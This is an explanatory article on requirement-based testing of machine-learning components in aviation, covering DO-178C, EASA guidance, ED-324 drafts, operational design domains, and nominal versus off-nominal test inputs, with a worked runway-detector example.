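# Requirement-Based Testing of Machine-Learning Components with Nominal and Off-Nominal Test Datasets

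## What is requirement-based testing, and why is it hard to apply to a learned component?

In requirement-based testing, engineers verify software by deriving every test from a written statement of what the software must do. The requirement determines both the input to try and the output to expect, and engineers can show which test checks which requirement. Makers of aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices all use some form of it. Aviation has unusually detailed rules, and since 2019 its standards committees have been working on the harder case of software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image.

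### From requirement to test in ordinary code

The reference for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE published as ED-12C. Under it, system engineers give the software team the requirements for the software. The team refines these into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from, and then writes the source code. The team also records the links in both directions, so that an auditor can trace a piece of code back to the reason for it.

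Suppose the system must warn the crew before the aircraft lands with its wheels up. A high-level requirement might read, "When radio altitude is below 500 feet and any landing-gear leg is not locked down, the software shall sound the gear warning." (Real gear warnings also depend on other inputs, such as flap and throttle settings.) The low-level requirements would add units, sampling rate and the exact comparison, and the code would be a single `if` statement with two conditions.

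DO-178C has two kinds of test case. Normal range test cases use valid inputs, including values at the edges of the valid range, and step the software through the states that occur in normal operation. For example, they check that when a leg is unlocked, the gear warning sounds at 499 feet but not at 500. Robustness test cases use invalid inputs and abnormal conditions, such as out-of-range numbers, corrupted messages from another system or a start-up after a power interruption. If a failing altimeter sends −9,999 feet, code that only checks whether the altitude is below 500 will sound the warning. Whether that is correct depends on the requirement for invalid altitudes. If there isn't one, the test has shown that the requirements are incomplete. For learned components, nominal and off-nominal test datasets correspond roughly to these two kinds of test case.

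Engineers then measure coverage by checking that every requirement has tests and recording which parts of the code execute when those tests run. The second measurement is called structural coverage. If a part never executes, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Sometimes the team has deliberately switched the code off for this aircraft, and then they have to show that it stays off. If a programmer left in a branch that silences the gear warning during maintenance, no requirement-based test would enter it, and the coverage record would show that it never ran.

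The coverage the team needs depends on the component's design assurance level (DAL), which is the level of rigour required of it in aviation. Safety engineers set the DAL based on the worst credible effect of a failure.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | Decision coverage |
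| C | Major | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | DO-178C does not apply |

For the gear warning, one test with both conditions true executes every statement, which is enough for level C. Decision coverage also needs a test in which the warning stays off. Modified condition/decision coverage requires showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: low altitude with a leg unlocked, low altitude with all legs locked, and high altitude with a leg unlocked.

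These tests are far from exhaustive. Those at 499 and 500 feet can stand in for thousands of other altitudes because the code treats every altitude below 500 feet alike. Testers call such a group of inputs an equivalence class. A few tests can give confidence because a reviewer can read the code and confirm that it treats every input in the class alike.

### What breaks when the behaviour is learned

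Engineers reach for machine learning where they cannot write the rule down. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give perception in degraded visual environments as an example of a task that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. A neural network for such a task repeats one simple operation many times. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a table of weights $W$, adds offsets $b$ and replaces negative results with zero:

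$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b)$$

A programmer writes this operation, but the values in $W$ and $b$, often millions of them, come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. An auditor can trace the code to a requirement to multiply matrices, but there is no such requirement for an individual weight, even though the weights determine whether the network detects the runway.

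The joint committee of SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE described this gap in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Existing standards depend on a design that people made for other people to understand and audit, with source code traceable to functional requirements. A machine produces the low-level design of a learned model, and that design does not trace directly to functional needs. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly warned that the flow-down of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour, and that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Any trace from requirements to a learned model's behaviour would therefore have to include the data.

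A learned component is also harder to maintain. When engineers correct a line of ordinary code, they can work out which functions the change affects and rerun only their tests. Retraining a network to improve its performance in rain can change every weight, including those it uses in sunshine, so the earlier sunshine results are no longer valid for the retrained network.

Structural coverage is a bigger problem than traceability because engineers can still measure it, and the result looks excellent even when the test is irrelevant. A single image passes through every layer and so executes every statement. The only branches in the arithmetic are comparisons with zero, and one image will usually send some of them each way. A photograph of a cat would therefore give full statement coverage of a runway detector, and DO-178C requires only statement coverage at level C. Some researchers instead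 measure which of the network's internal units a test set activates. But an inactive unit doesn't correspond to any requirement, so engineers can't look up what it should do, as they can for an unexecuted branch in ordinary code.

A test also needs an expected output. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. For the gear warning, the requirement itself is the oracle, but a requirement that the network shall detect runways cannot be, because nobody can define "runway" in terms of pixel values, and a network would be unnecessary if they could. In practice, people label the images one at a time. There are about $10^{473{,}479}$ possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, so people can label only a tiny fraction of them.

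Ordinary software also has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so the number of inputs matters less than it seems to. A learned component lacks equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that engineers can expect the software to treat alike. Two pictures of the same runway in light fog may look identical to a person, but a reviewer cannot tell from the weights whether the network will treat them alike. A correct answer on one is statistical evidence about the other, and its strength depends on how the engineers chose the pictures.

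Requirement-based testing still partly works for a learned component. The code that multiplies the matrices, resizes the image and formats the output is ordinary software, and DO-178C still fits it. Engineers can also still derive tests from a high-level requirement if it states a measurable level of performance. They lose the lower tier, where low-level requirements explained the code and structural coverage was used to check that explanation. The SAE and EUROCAE committee calls the affected part a machine-learning (ML) constituent. It consists of one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, and engineers treat it as a single entity for assurance. An ML constituent may contain several hardware and software items, or it may be a portion of one item. The existing standards still apply to everything outside it.

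Inside it, the committee holds that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is a much looser standard than the one for the gear warning, where one wrong output at 499 feet is a defect that somebody has to explain and resolve. A runway detector will get some test images wrong, so somebody has to decide how many errors, and which ones, are acceptable. Yet the committee also holds that a deployed model is software like any other, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The two statements are consistent only if somebody sets the threshold and chooses the test images before the test.

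### Training, validation and test sets

The component's developers also need images for other purposes. In supervised learning, where every example is labeled with the right answer, they divide these images into three sets. The training algorithm uses the training set to adjust the weights. The developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model, for instance with more layers or a longer training run, and to pick one. They use the test set only after that, to measure the model they picked.

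"Validation" is easy to misread here because it means different things in aviation and machine learning. To an aviation engineer, validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones, and verification means checking that the product meets them. In machine learning, developers use a validation set to make design choices, which is neither of these checks. The test set supplies the verification evidence.

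Keeping the sets apart matters because choosing by score inflates the score. Say that a team trains twenty models, each of which would in truth be right on 90% of images, and tries them all on the same 1,000 pictures. Chance moves each measured score by a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or about one percentage point. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 1.9 standard errors too high, near 91.8%, though it is no better than the rest. Models that make similar mistakes show a smaller effect. A fresh test set removes the bias, but only for as long as it stays fresh: a team that fails the test, retrains and tries again on the same images is gradually turning its test set into another validation set.

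Similar images can undermine the separation between training and test data without anyone noticing. A camera on an approaching aircraft records many nearly identical frames every second. If a developer splits the frames at random, almost every test image will closely match a training image, and the test will mostly measure memorization. Keeping all the frames from a given flight or airport in the same set avoids this.

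### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs back up through tests of increasingly large assemblies, each checked against the requirements at the same level on the left. Training does not fit the V, because a model can be finished mathematically well before it exists as software on an aircraft computer. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine vision for aircraft, therefore adapted the V into a W, which their report *CoDANN II* (2021) sets out.

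The first descent of the W starts from the system or subsystem requirements. Engineers allocate some of these to the ML component, then collect and prepare the data, plan the learning process and train the model. The middle peak is the verification of the learning process, where they test the trained model, usually still on the computers that trained it. If the model falls short, they go back to the training or the data.

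The second descent turns the trained model into an implementation for the target hardware, which changes the model. Aircraft computers have limited memory and power, so engineers often store weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. If each integer step represents 1/128, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 0.7344. One such change is harmless, but several million together can make the model give the wrong answer on a borderline image. Software that merges layers or reorders sums introduces further differences. Engineers therefore verify the model again in the form that will run in service, called the "inference model". They can see directly what the conversion changed by running the same test images through both versions. The last climb continues with independent verification of the data and the learning, then of the ML component's requirements, and finally of the whole subsystem's requirements.

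Development is less orderly than the W diagram suggests. Teams collect data, train, find a weakness and collect more data, often throughout the product's life. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) proposes building this loop into the W by combining the W with DevOps, a style of software development organised as a continuous cycle. Every pass through the combined process must still include both verifications, so teams need a continuing supply of test data that the developers have not yet seen.

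### Who is writing the rules

EASA's concept paper on artificial intelligence is the most developed guidance from a regulator in this field, though it is not legally binding. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with a person and can act under oversight. These levels describe how human and machine divide the work and are separate from design assurance levels. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 (advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) keeps Issue 02 as the basis for rulemaking.

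The public rulemaking began on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in which EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A second proposal, which will carry this general framework into the regulations of individual aviation domains, was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). It had not appeared by 10 September 2026, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA plans to decide on the general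 specifications in 2027.

Industry is writing the companion standard jointly through SAE, which calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324. The seventh draft, from August 2025, covered only supervised learning in models that do not adapt in service, and only up to DAL C or the equivalent levels for ground equipment. It excluded cybersecurity and human factors. An unsupervised component would fall under EASA's proposal, but the first issue of the industry standard would have no matching method for it.

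The cap at DAL C applies to the item, not to the whole function. Under ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, a function whose failure would be catastrophic can still include a level C item if an independent level A item guards against the same failure. A learned runway detector could therefore work alongside a conventional level A monitor, but could not replace it.

ED-324 is late. A first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments by its close in April 2025, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026 but missed that target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324 among the standards under development, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information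 and worked use cases are targeted for June 2027. Until then, developers have to argue each case from drafts and guidance, and the details of those drafts may change.

For spaceflight, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) published a machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, in November 2024. It offers guidance on developing and qualifying learned components for space systems but, unlike an ECSS standard, imposes no requirements.

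## How is a system requirement turned into something a learned component can be tested against?

Engineers carry a requirement for a learned component down through four levels: the function of the whole system, the ML constituent, the model inside it, and the datasets. In Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, objectives DA-02 to DA-09 concern writing the requirements, and LM-10 concerns testing the trained model against them.

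This section illustrates the steps with an invented runway detector, and all its figures are made up. A camera in the nose of a small airliner takes pictures during a visual approach, and a neural network looks for the runway in each one. An ordinary program then compares the detected outline of the runway with the position expected from satellite navigation and an airport database. If the two disagree, the program blanks the pilots' display. Otherwise, the system draws the outline on it.

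### From the system to the model

The system requirement reads:

> On approach to a paved runway, the system shall show the pilots where the runway is or indicate that it cannot. The probability that the displayed position is misleading at any moment shall not exceed 1 in 100,000.

Nobody could test the network against this requirement, because it doesn't define "misleading" and its limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to the whole system. If trials show that the comparison program catches 999 of every 1,000 misleading outlines, the network may produce a misleading outline in one of every 100 pictures, because 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000. This assumes that the program catches the network's real mistakes as reliably as it caught those in the trials.

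The engineers also decide that an outline is misleading if any of its four corners is off by more than a quarter of a degree, as seen from the aircraft. This completes the safety requirement for the ML constituent. Under DA-02, they must also specify its functional, operational, interface and information-security requirements, and any other non-functional ones. A network that never reported a runway would never give a misleading outline, so the engineers add a functional requirement that it report the runway in at least 95% of pictures. EASA expects the operational requirements to include detecting inputs from outside the conditions that the constituent was designed for.

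For the model, the team converts the tolerance from degrees to pixels. The camera spreads 32 degrees of view over 2,048 pixels, so a quarter of a degree is about 16 pixels. To save memory, the team halves the resolution of each picture before the network processes it, which reduces the tolerance to 8 pixels. Under DA-05, the team records this resizing as a pre-processing requirement, because the aircraft has to prepare pictures exactly as the developers did. Under DA-06, it describes a preliminary architecture that shows where the resizing, the network and the comparison program sit.

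Halving the pictures is what engineers call a derived requirement, because the system requirement does not call for it. The team passes it to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment (DA-08), and validates it and works out what it affects (DA-09). After halving, a runway 18 metres wide seen from 3,000 metres away is only about 11 pixels across, so an outline could be 8 pixels off, lie mostly on the grass and still count as correct. The safety engineers might respond by limiting the detector to runways at least 30 metres wide.

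### Writing down the operating conditions

That limit belongs in the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the constituent has to work. Under DA-03, applicants define the ODD's parameters and trace them, where they can, to those of the operational domain, which covers the whole system. For the runway detector the two might look like this:

| Parameter | Whole system | Runway detector |
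|---|---|---|
| Distance to start of runway | 0–6,000 m | 300–3,000 m |
| Lateral offset from centreline | Up to 10% of distance | Up to 5% of distance |
| Time of day | Day and night | Sun at least 5° above horizon |
| Visibility | At least 1,500 m | At least 5,000 m |
| Precipitation | Any | None to moderate rain |
| Runway width | At least 18 m | At least 30 m |
| Image blur from vibration | Not a system parameter | Up to 2 pixels |

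EASA accepts narrower parameter ranges for the constituent than for the system where the model performs well enough in only part of the system's domain. The system must then handle the rest of the domain another way, which this display does by showing that the position is unavailable. In exceptional cases, a range may be wider than the system's if this improves the model. Subject-matter experts then review the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies under DA-07, as part of validating all the requirements.

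EASA lets developers decide how to produce such a table. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a five-step method. First, engineers describe how people will use the system, including scenarios in which it is outside its limits. Second, they tabulate the operational domain in a format borrowed from a standard for automated driving, with each row marked as an included or excluded condition. Third, they break the system into functions and identify the learned ones. Fourth, they derive an ODD for each learned constituent. Finally, they choose the model's inputs and architecture.

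In the fourth step, which has most of the detail, the engineers go through the system's conditions one by one and keep those that matter to the constituent's function. They restate these in terms of what the constituent can perceive, add the characteristics of its sensors, and search standards and existing datasets for conditions they have missed. The ODD table also has two columns that the system's table lacks, which give each parameter's distribution and the sensor that supplies the parameter.

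Werner and colleagues tried the method on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system in which neural networks replace a very large table of precomputed advice to pilots. The system operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the network that gives vertical advice uses only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. The researchers calculated the limit on that difference from the system's own figures, so a reviewer can check it without knowing anything about neural networks. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network's time horizon is at most 60 seconds, so the gap can close by at most 10,000 feet.

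The finished ODD for vertical advice has 16 attributes. MLEAP, a research project on methods for approving machine learning in aviation, had published an ODD with only six attributes, all numerical ranges, for a related collision-avoidance system. That ODD did not include aircraft type, so a dataset full of helicopters would have met it.

The distribution column is mostly empty, though. Werner and colleagues filled it in only for parameters with a single value, because the other distributions would depend on the data collected. But they also describe the ODD as a blueprint for collecting that data, which makes the procedure circular. A team would have to get the distributions from another source, such as traffic records, before collecting data. By their own count, the case study fully met eight of the eleven EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three, including DA-03,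 which covers the set of ODD parameters.

The ODD also sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, following earlier research, and assumes no GPS error. Taken literally, these single values put every real flight outside the ODD.

The table format cannot express a range that depends on another parameter, although EASA expects such dependencies. This would affect the runway detector too, because its lateral offset can reach 150 metres at a distance of 3,000 metres but only 15 metres at 300. A table of separate ranges would also allow an offset of 150 metres at a distance of 300, where the near end of the runway would be outside the picture for an aircraft flying parallel to it. EASA calls such combinations infeasible corner cases and wants developers to identify them. Otherwise testers will generate them and report meaningless failures.

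### Three forms of requirement

The last level is the dataset. Under DA-04, applicants write requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labelling and protection from corruption. They also specify how complete and representative each dataset must be, and how independent the training, validation and test sets must be of one another. EASA expects these requirements to be stricter at higher assurance levels, and it might accept some overlap between the training and test sets for low-criticality uses.

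The engineers can now write testable statements for the runway detector. N marks nominal inputs, which come from inside the ODD with everything working; O marks off-nominal inputs; and D marks the data.

| | Statement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | The detector shall give a misleading outline on at most 1% of pictures. | Threshold |
| N2 | The detector shall report a runway on at least 95% of pictures. | Threshold |
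| N3 | If a runway and a parallel taxiway are both in view, the detector shall not outline the taxiway. | Every input |
| O1 | If fog, darkness or a covered lens hides the runway, the detector shall report no runway. | Every input |
| O2 | In conditions that the system allows but the ODD does not, such as heavy rain, the detector shall give a misleading outline on at most 1% of pictures. | Threshold |
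| D1 | The nominal test set shall hold one picture from each of at least 1,000 approaches, none at an airport in the training data, with corners labelled to within 2 pixels. | Data |

N1 is about a population of pictures, and the team sees only a sample of it. It might seem that ten misleading outlines in 1,000 pictures would be a pass. But a detector slightly worse than the requirement would do that well more than half the time. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of four or fewer would be

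$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{1000}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{1000-k}\approx 0.029,$$

and the chance of five or fewer would be about 0.066. A team that wants 95% confidence can therefore accept no more than four. The calculation assumes independent pictures, which is why D1 specifies one per approach. A pass also applies only to the mix of conditions from which the pictures came. If most were taken in sunshine, the team has learned little about rain.

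N3 is different because a single outline on a taxiway refutes it, and passing tests cannot prove it unless the testers can try every input. If the detector passes 1,000 independent tests of N3, the team can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.3% of such pictures, which is again a threshold. Formal proof could in principle do better, but EASA considers current methods limited to local evaluations, which cover only the surroundings of particular inputs. Engineers also could not state N3 formally, since nobody can define a taxiway in pixels.

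Sometimes there are few enough inputs to test them all. In PYCASX, engineers can compare the network with the original table entry by entry. A proposed design called Safety Net adds a small table of corrections for the entries the network gets wrong, so that the network and the corrections together reproduce the original table exactly.

The team checks D1 by inspecting the data, without running the network, so passing D1 doesn't show how well the detector works. But if D1 fails, perhaps because half the pictures come from one airport, the calculation for N1 is invalid.

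EASA separates two of these checks. Under LM-09, the applicant measures the trained model's performance on the test set and feeds the result back into the safety assessment. Under LM-10, the applicant verifies the model against its requirements, preferably with requirement-based tests, and confirms that the test cases cover all of them. The separation is useful because a detector could satisfy N1 with 99.6% of its outlines correct and still outline the taxiway instead of the runway at the few airports where the two run close together. LM-10 covers only requirements that engineers can check on the trained model, so they check a limit on response time later, once the model runs on the aircraft's computer.

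### Where the expected answer comes from

The obvious test oracle for N1 is a label. People can mark the runway's four corners by hand, or a program can calculate them from the runway's surveyed position and the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. If a label can be 2 pixels off and the tolerance is 8, the testers should accept only outlines within 6 pixels of the label. Otherwise, they will pass some that are really 9 or 10 pixels off.

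A simulator avoids this problem because it sets the positions of the runway and the camera, so the correct answer is known exactly. Testers still need real pictures to find out whether the network responds to simulated pictures as it does to real ones.

Some statements can be tested without knowing the exact runway outline. For O1, the only acceptable output is "no runway". For N3, a badly placed outline still passes if it isn't on the taxiway. Engineers can also check whether an output is possible. On a straight approach, perspective makes the far end of a runway look narrower than the near end, so an outline that widens with distance is wrong in any image.

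When nobody has labelled the pictures, testers can use a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. If they shift a picture ten pixels to the right, the network's outline should move by the same amount. This lets them test on thousands of hours of unlabelled video. But the test only checks that the outputs are consistent, so a network that wrongly outlines the taxiway in both pictures still passes.

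### Generating the inputs from the requirement

Even with an oracle, testing N3 requires pictures of runways beside taxiways, and a recorded dataset may contain only a few. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates such pictures from the requirement itself. It writes each requirement in a fixed form: if a precondition holds, then the learned component shall satisfy a postcondition, which supplies the oracle. The precondition combines terms from a glossary, each naming a feature that is either present in a picture or absent.

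One of their requirements, based on a Virginia law against following too closely, is that a self-driving car's network shall not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The researchers deliberately made the precondition narrower than the law's and the postcondition more lenient, since the network doesn't have to brake. A network that violates the requirement therefore also breaks the law, but one that passes may still be driving illegally.

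The method has three stages. First, programs label the existing training pictures with glossary terms. For driving scenes, a program reads the terms from a graph of the objects and the relations between them, such as which car is in which lane. For faces and animals, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question for each term, and for handwritten digits a program measures thickness, slant and height. Second, the researchers select the pictures that meet one precondition and use them to fine-tune Flux, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. They train only a small add-on to Flux, and this training took 50 to 85 minutes on average on one graphics processor. Third, they generate new pictures, run the network on them and check its outputs against the postcondition.

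Mozumder and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each requirement. When they trained a single add-on for several requirements together, the images matched the preconditions less well. Two existing test-generation methods also did badly, but they were not designed to target preconditions.

The researchers wrote 23 requirements for four datasets and generated 1,000 tests for each, ten times over.

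| Dataset | Requirements | Example | Generated tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | Label a very thick 7 as 7 | About 97% or more, except under 90% for thick 7s |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 6 | Detect eyeglasses on a person with a hat | Under 90% for two to four requirements, depending on who labelled the training pictures |
| SGSM (simulated driving) | 7 | Slow down for a red or yellow light | 99.7% or more for four requirements, much lower for three |
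| ImageNet (photographs) | 4 | Label an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs as some kind of bird | 93.7% to 99.5% across three networks |

The digit network's weakness on very thick 7s is a good argument for testing by requirement. The network classified 99.49% of the ordinary test set correctly, but very thick 7s make up less than 1% of the dataset, so errors on them barely affected the average. In the ImageNet tests, networks that should have reported an insect often answered "daisy" for a moth sitting on a daisy. This is arguably a defect in the requirement, which assumes that a picture has one subject. One network also mistook insects for ticks, which is plainly a defect in the network.

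For each of the ten cases with a pass rate below 90%, several of the researchers independently looked at 30 failures. They judged every picture realistic, but some failures were not the network's fault. One driving requirement was that the network accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. All 30 failures showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate and the generator had produced the wrong scene. The researchers removed pictures with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the fine-tuning data and tried again. One test in 1,000 then failed, and that picture did not meet the precondition either.

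Mozumder and colleagues report failures for 17 of the 19 requirements on the first three datasets, and false positive rates below 11.5%. These rates are easy to misread because they are shares of all tests. For the green-light requirement, false failures were 11.3% of all tests but, going by the sample, 100% of the failures, so 16 is a fairer count than 17. A developer who has to investigate the failures will care about the share of them that are false.

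The red-light requirement failed very often, although the images did match its precondition. The light was so far away that a driver would not slow down yet. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance, such as 25 metres, to the requirement.

### Do generated pictures count as tests?

A generated picture can show that a component fails a requirement such as N3. If a person agrees that the picture shows a runway and a taxiway, and sees the outline on the taxiway, it matters little where the picture came from. EASA also allows synthetic data to complement collected data that is incomplete or unrepresentative.

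Passes are weaker evidence than failures, because a pass on a picture that doesn't meet the requirement's precondition raises the pass rate without providing evidence about the requirement. Automatic classifiers judged that 91.9% of the generated pictures met their preconditions across the first three datasets, but only 82.3% did for driving, and as few as 65% for one driving requirement. Some of the mismatches were classifier errors. The manual check of the ten worst cases covered only failures, so it could not correct the inflated pass rate.

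Incorrect labels also cause problems at this stage. The researchers examined ten real photographs that people had labelled as showing eyeglasses and wavy hair, and on which the classifiers disagreed. They found one person without glasses and four without wavy hair. The generator and the classifiers had both learned from labels like these.

Generated pictures are a poor basis for a threshold such as N1. The generator learned their proportions from the selected training pictures, and those proportions may not match what the component will encounter in service. Mozumder and colleagues also measured realism by closeness to the training data, so generated pictures can score well even if the training data left something out. If no training picture shows a runway with fresh rubber marks, fine-tuning will not teach the generator to draw them. A test set made this way is also hard to reconcile with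 the independence between training and test data that EASA asks for under DA-04.

A simulator is better than a generator when a requirement includes a distance. The driving pictures came from a simulator, which could have placed the other vehicle at exactly 9 or 11 metres, something the generator failed to learn. Generators are more useful for features that are easy to name but hard to model, such as worn paint or a wet surface reflecting the sky. For the runway detector, a team might use a simulator to set distance and lateral offset, and a generator to vary the surface. Those pictures could disprove N3, but they could not replace any of the 1,000 real approaches in D1.

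## Which inputs are nominal and which are off-nominal?

The runway detector has separate requirements for nominal and off-nominal pictures, so testers have to decide which pictures are which. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, sorted the inputs of learned components into classes according to where they lie relative to the ODD. They wrote the classification as groundwork for ED-324. For the runway detector, it might look like this:

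| Class | Definition | Example picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from its boundary | A 45-metre-wide runway from 1,500 metres, in light rain |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at an extreme value | The same runway and weather from 3,000 metres |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner of the ODD, with several parameters at extreme values | A 30-metre-wide runway from 3,000 metres, in visibility of 5,000 metres |
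| Infeasible corner case | A combination of extreme values that the function was never meant to handle | An aircraft 300 metres from the runway and 150 metres to one side |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | A runway in heavy rain |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of an error in handling the data | A picture from 200 metres, logged as 656 because a program confused feet with metres |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD on every listed parameter, but outside it if the list were complete | A runway under fresh snow on a clear day |

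Kaakai and colleagues group outliers, inliers and novelties together as anomalies. They count infeasible corner cases among the outliers.

### The flight-envelope example

Their own example is a flight envelope, the set of speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft may fly. Speed is given as a Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the speed of sound. The ML constituent works during take-off, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. That range includes the airfield beside the Dead Sea, about 1,240 feet below sea level. But the developers have too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so they give the model inside the constituent a smaller ODD that starts at 0 feet.

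| Mach | Altitude (feet) | Class for the model | Class for the constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0 | 0 | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4 | 0 | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4 | −1,300 | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| 0 | 15,000 | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

The point at Mach 0.1 and 0 feet is at the model's lower altitude limit but 1,300 feet above the constituent's, so it is an edge case for the model and nominal for the constituent. Readers of a test report therefore need to know the ODD to interpret the label "nominal".

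The correct response also depends on the ODD. An input of Mach 0.2 and −500 feet is nominal for the constituent but an outlier for the model, which should never receive it. The constituent therefore has to produce a correct answer another way, perhaps with a conventional formula.

Correcting the ODD can also change an input's class. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they forgot a requirement and should have set the limit at Mach 0.5 instead of 0.4. If they forgot it, every test classed Mach 0.45 at 1,000 feet as an outlier even though it is an ordinary take-off condition in service.

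Kaakai and colleagues define a corner case inconsistently. They first require "at least one" parameter to be at an extreme value, which would make every edge case a corner case, although they also say that the classes do not overlap. In a later passage on infeasible corner cases, they require two or more. They probably meant the second definition, since every corner case in their example fits it.

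Mach 0 at 15,000 feet has been described as infeasible because no runway exists at that altitude. Testers should still try it, since a blocked airspeed probe can read zero at any height. A stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet has no correct take-off setting, so the test should check only that the system rejects the input.

Deciding that a combination is infeasible also takes some care. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes combinations that are physically impossible from those that are merely improbable. Engineers can exclude impossible combinations by calculation, but need the certification authority's agreement to exclude improbable ones. The missing runway at 15,000 feet fits neither category, because it depends on where people have built airports. The highest airport, in the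 Chinese province of Sichuan, is already at about 14,470 feet.

### Inputs that only look nominal

Range checks catch outliers, because at least one listed parameter has a value outside its limits. They cannot catch inliers or novelties.

In the flight-envelope example, a scaling error turns a record of Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet into one of Mach 0.35 at 2,000 feet. This moves the recorded altitude from far outside the ODD to well inside it. If the record gets into the training data, the model may learn to respond at 2,000 feet as it should at 20,000. If the error happens in flight, the model may respond as it should at 2,000 feet while the aircraft is at 20,000. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing inputs from dissimilar sources. For instance, an altitude from satellite navigation would not share a scaling error in the barometric altitude.

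That comparison does not help identify a novelty, because every recorded value is correct. In one example, an aircraft takes off from 14,000 feet in unusually warm air. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same true airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The training data came from colder days, but the ODD does not show this because it lists only speed and altitude. The model responds at Mach 0.3 as it should at Mach 0.225.

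The size of that error is unrealistic. The speed of sound rises with the square root of absolute temperature, and standard air at 14,000 feet is at about 260 kelvin. If temperature alone reduced the Mach number from 0.3 to 0.225 at the same airspeed, the air would have to be at

$$260 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.225}\right)^2 \approx 462 \text{ kelvin},$$

or about 190 °C. Air 30 degrees warmer than standard would lower Mach 0.3 only to about 0.284. The example still shows how a novelty arises, but a real one could be small enough for testers to mistake it for ordinary model error.

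Kaakai and colleagues doubt that a monitor could detect novelties in operation. They argue that if it could, the developers would already have made the relevant feature an ODD parameter, and the input would be nominal. This argument is convincing when the component receives only two numbers, but weaker when it receives camera images, because a picture contains far more information than the ODD parameters capture. A monitor that compares whole pictures with the training set might flag fresh snow as unfamiliar, even if nobody had thought of listing snow cover as a parameter. Kaakai and colleagues accept that a monitor can sometimes detect the effects of a novelty, for instance when the novelty pushes the model's output outside a permitted range.

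### Can anyone list the ODD completely?

Novelties exist because the list of parameters is incomplete. Completing the list looks feasible for some components. The experimental collision-avoidance network VerticalCAS has only five inputs: the relative altitude of the other aircraft, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time to their closest approach and the previous advice to the pilot. Nothing else can influence its output, and Stefani and colleagues use these five inputs as its ODD.

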